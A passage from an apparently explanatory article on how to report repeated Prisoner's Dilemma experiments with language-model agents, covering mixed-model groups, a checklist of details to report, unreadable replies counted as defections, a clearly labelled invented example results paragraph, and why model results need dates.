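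Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo each lasted 12 months when playing with copies of themselves. When one of the five agents was GPT-4o-mini, the DeepSeek-V3 group still lasted 12 months, but the GPT-4-turbo group averaged only 3.7. The two models would have seemed equally dependable from the self-play results alone.

### What to report

A report on a repeated-game experiment should include the following details, so that a reader can rerun the experiment without contacting the researchers and see which explanations they have ruled out.

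| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates of the runs | Providers change and withdraw models |
| Temperature, token limit, reasoning effort and seeds | These affect how much the agent reasons and whether its reply reaches a move |
| Full prompts, as sent in each round | Others can check that two versions describe the same game |
| Goal sentence, or a statement that there was none | An agent told to maximise its points may defect out of obedience |
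| Persona text and layout | Either can change the result |
| History layout and number of rounds shown | Old defections may keep a feud going |
| Answer schema and order of fields | Reasoning written after the move can't have influenced it |
| Number of retries and any added reminder | A reminder changes the prompt |
| Fallback rule and failure rate in each condition | Unreadable replies can look like a change in cooperation |
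| Number of runs and of different wordings | Many rounds from a few runs, or many runs of one text, are weak evidence |
| Result and spread for every version | An average can hide a prompt that reverses the behaviour |
| Dimensions not tested | Silence could pass for evidence of robustness |

The share of replies that the program can't read is easy to overlook. Ye and colleagues follow good practice by saving the full prompt, the raw reply and whether it was readable for every decision, but their papers don't report how often replies were unreadable. Those rates would be useful because their program records unreadable replies as defections. About three quarters of GPT-5.2's replies to the bulleted prompt would have had to be unreadable for these false defections alone to account for the whole drop in cooperation. That is unlikely, but fewer would have been enough if the false defections set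 off retaliation.

Most of the list can go in an appendix, as long as the main text gives the spread and the limits. The following results paragraph is invented, including the model and every number:

> Two copies of Model M (version of 14 August 2026, run 1–9 September) played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma under 12 prompts, which combined three stories, two persona layouts (prose or bullets) and two orders of the JSON fields (choice first or reason first). Each prompt had 60 runs, and all prompts told the agents to maximise their own points. Cooperation averaged 71%, ranging from 48% to 93% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 14 points after removing sampling noise. Writing the persona in bullets instead of prose lowered cooperation by 24 points (95% interval 20 to 28). After one retry, 0.4% of replies were unreadable with the choice first and 1.7% with the reason first; the program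 recorded these as defections. Our registered claim of at least 80% cooperation held for only four of the 12 prompts, so we classify it as implementation-sensitive. We did not test other languages, longer games or other opponents.

### Why results need dates

When a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it or test another prompt wording. Readers can then no longer check a claim such as "GPT-3.5 cooperates with cooperative partners", so it is more honest to put the claim in the past tense and give a date. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem as long as someone keeps a copy, which is a good reason to include at least one in every study.

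A model's name isn't a sufficient record, even while the model is available. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in both versions of their social-network study. In the May version, doubling the number of posts that agents saw raised a measure of clustering by opinion by 0.030, which was statistically significant, while making agents more active had no significant effect. In the October version, the effect of the extra posts was 0.001 (95% interval −0.018 to 0.021), and the effect of activity was significant. The two versions use different statistical tests, but that wouldn't change the size of an estimated effect. The difference could be due to the provider's service, the researchers' code or chance. Recording the exact model version and date for each run would help to narrow down the cause.

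Audits also lag behind releases. The models that played the Prisoner's Dilemma in the October 2026 paper were GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. By September, Zhou and colleagues were already using GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only to test whether they recognised experiments. Han and colleagues had some newer models play, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but they varied the payoffs, the language and the persona's character, not its layout. None of these studies shows whether a bulleted persona would make a flagship model of late 2026 defect.
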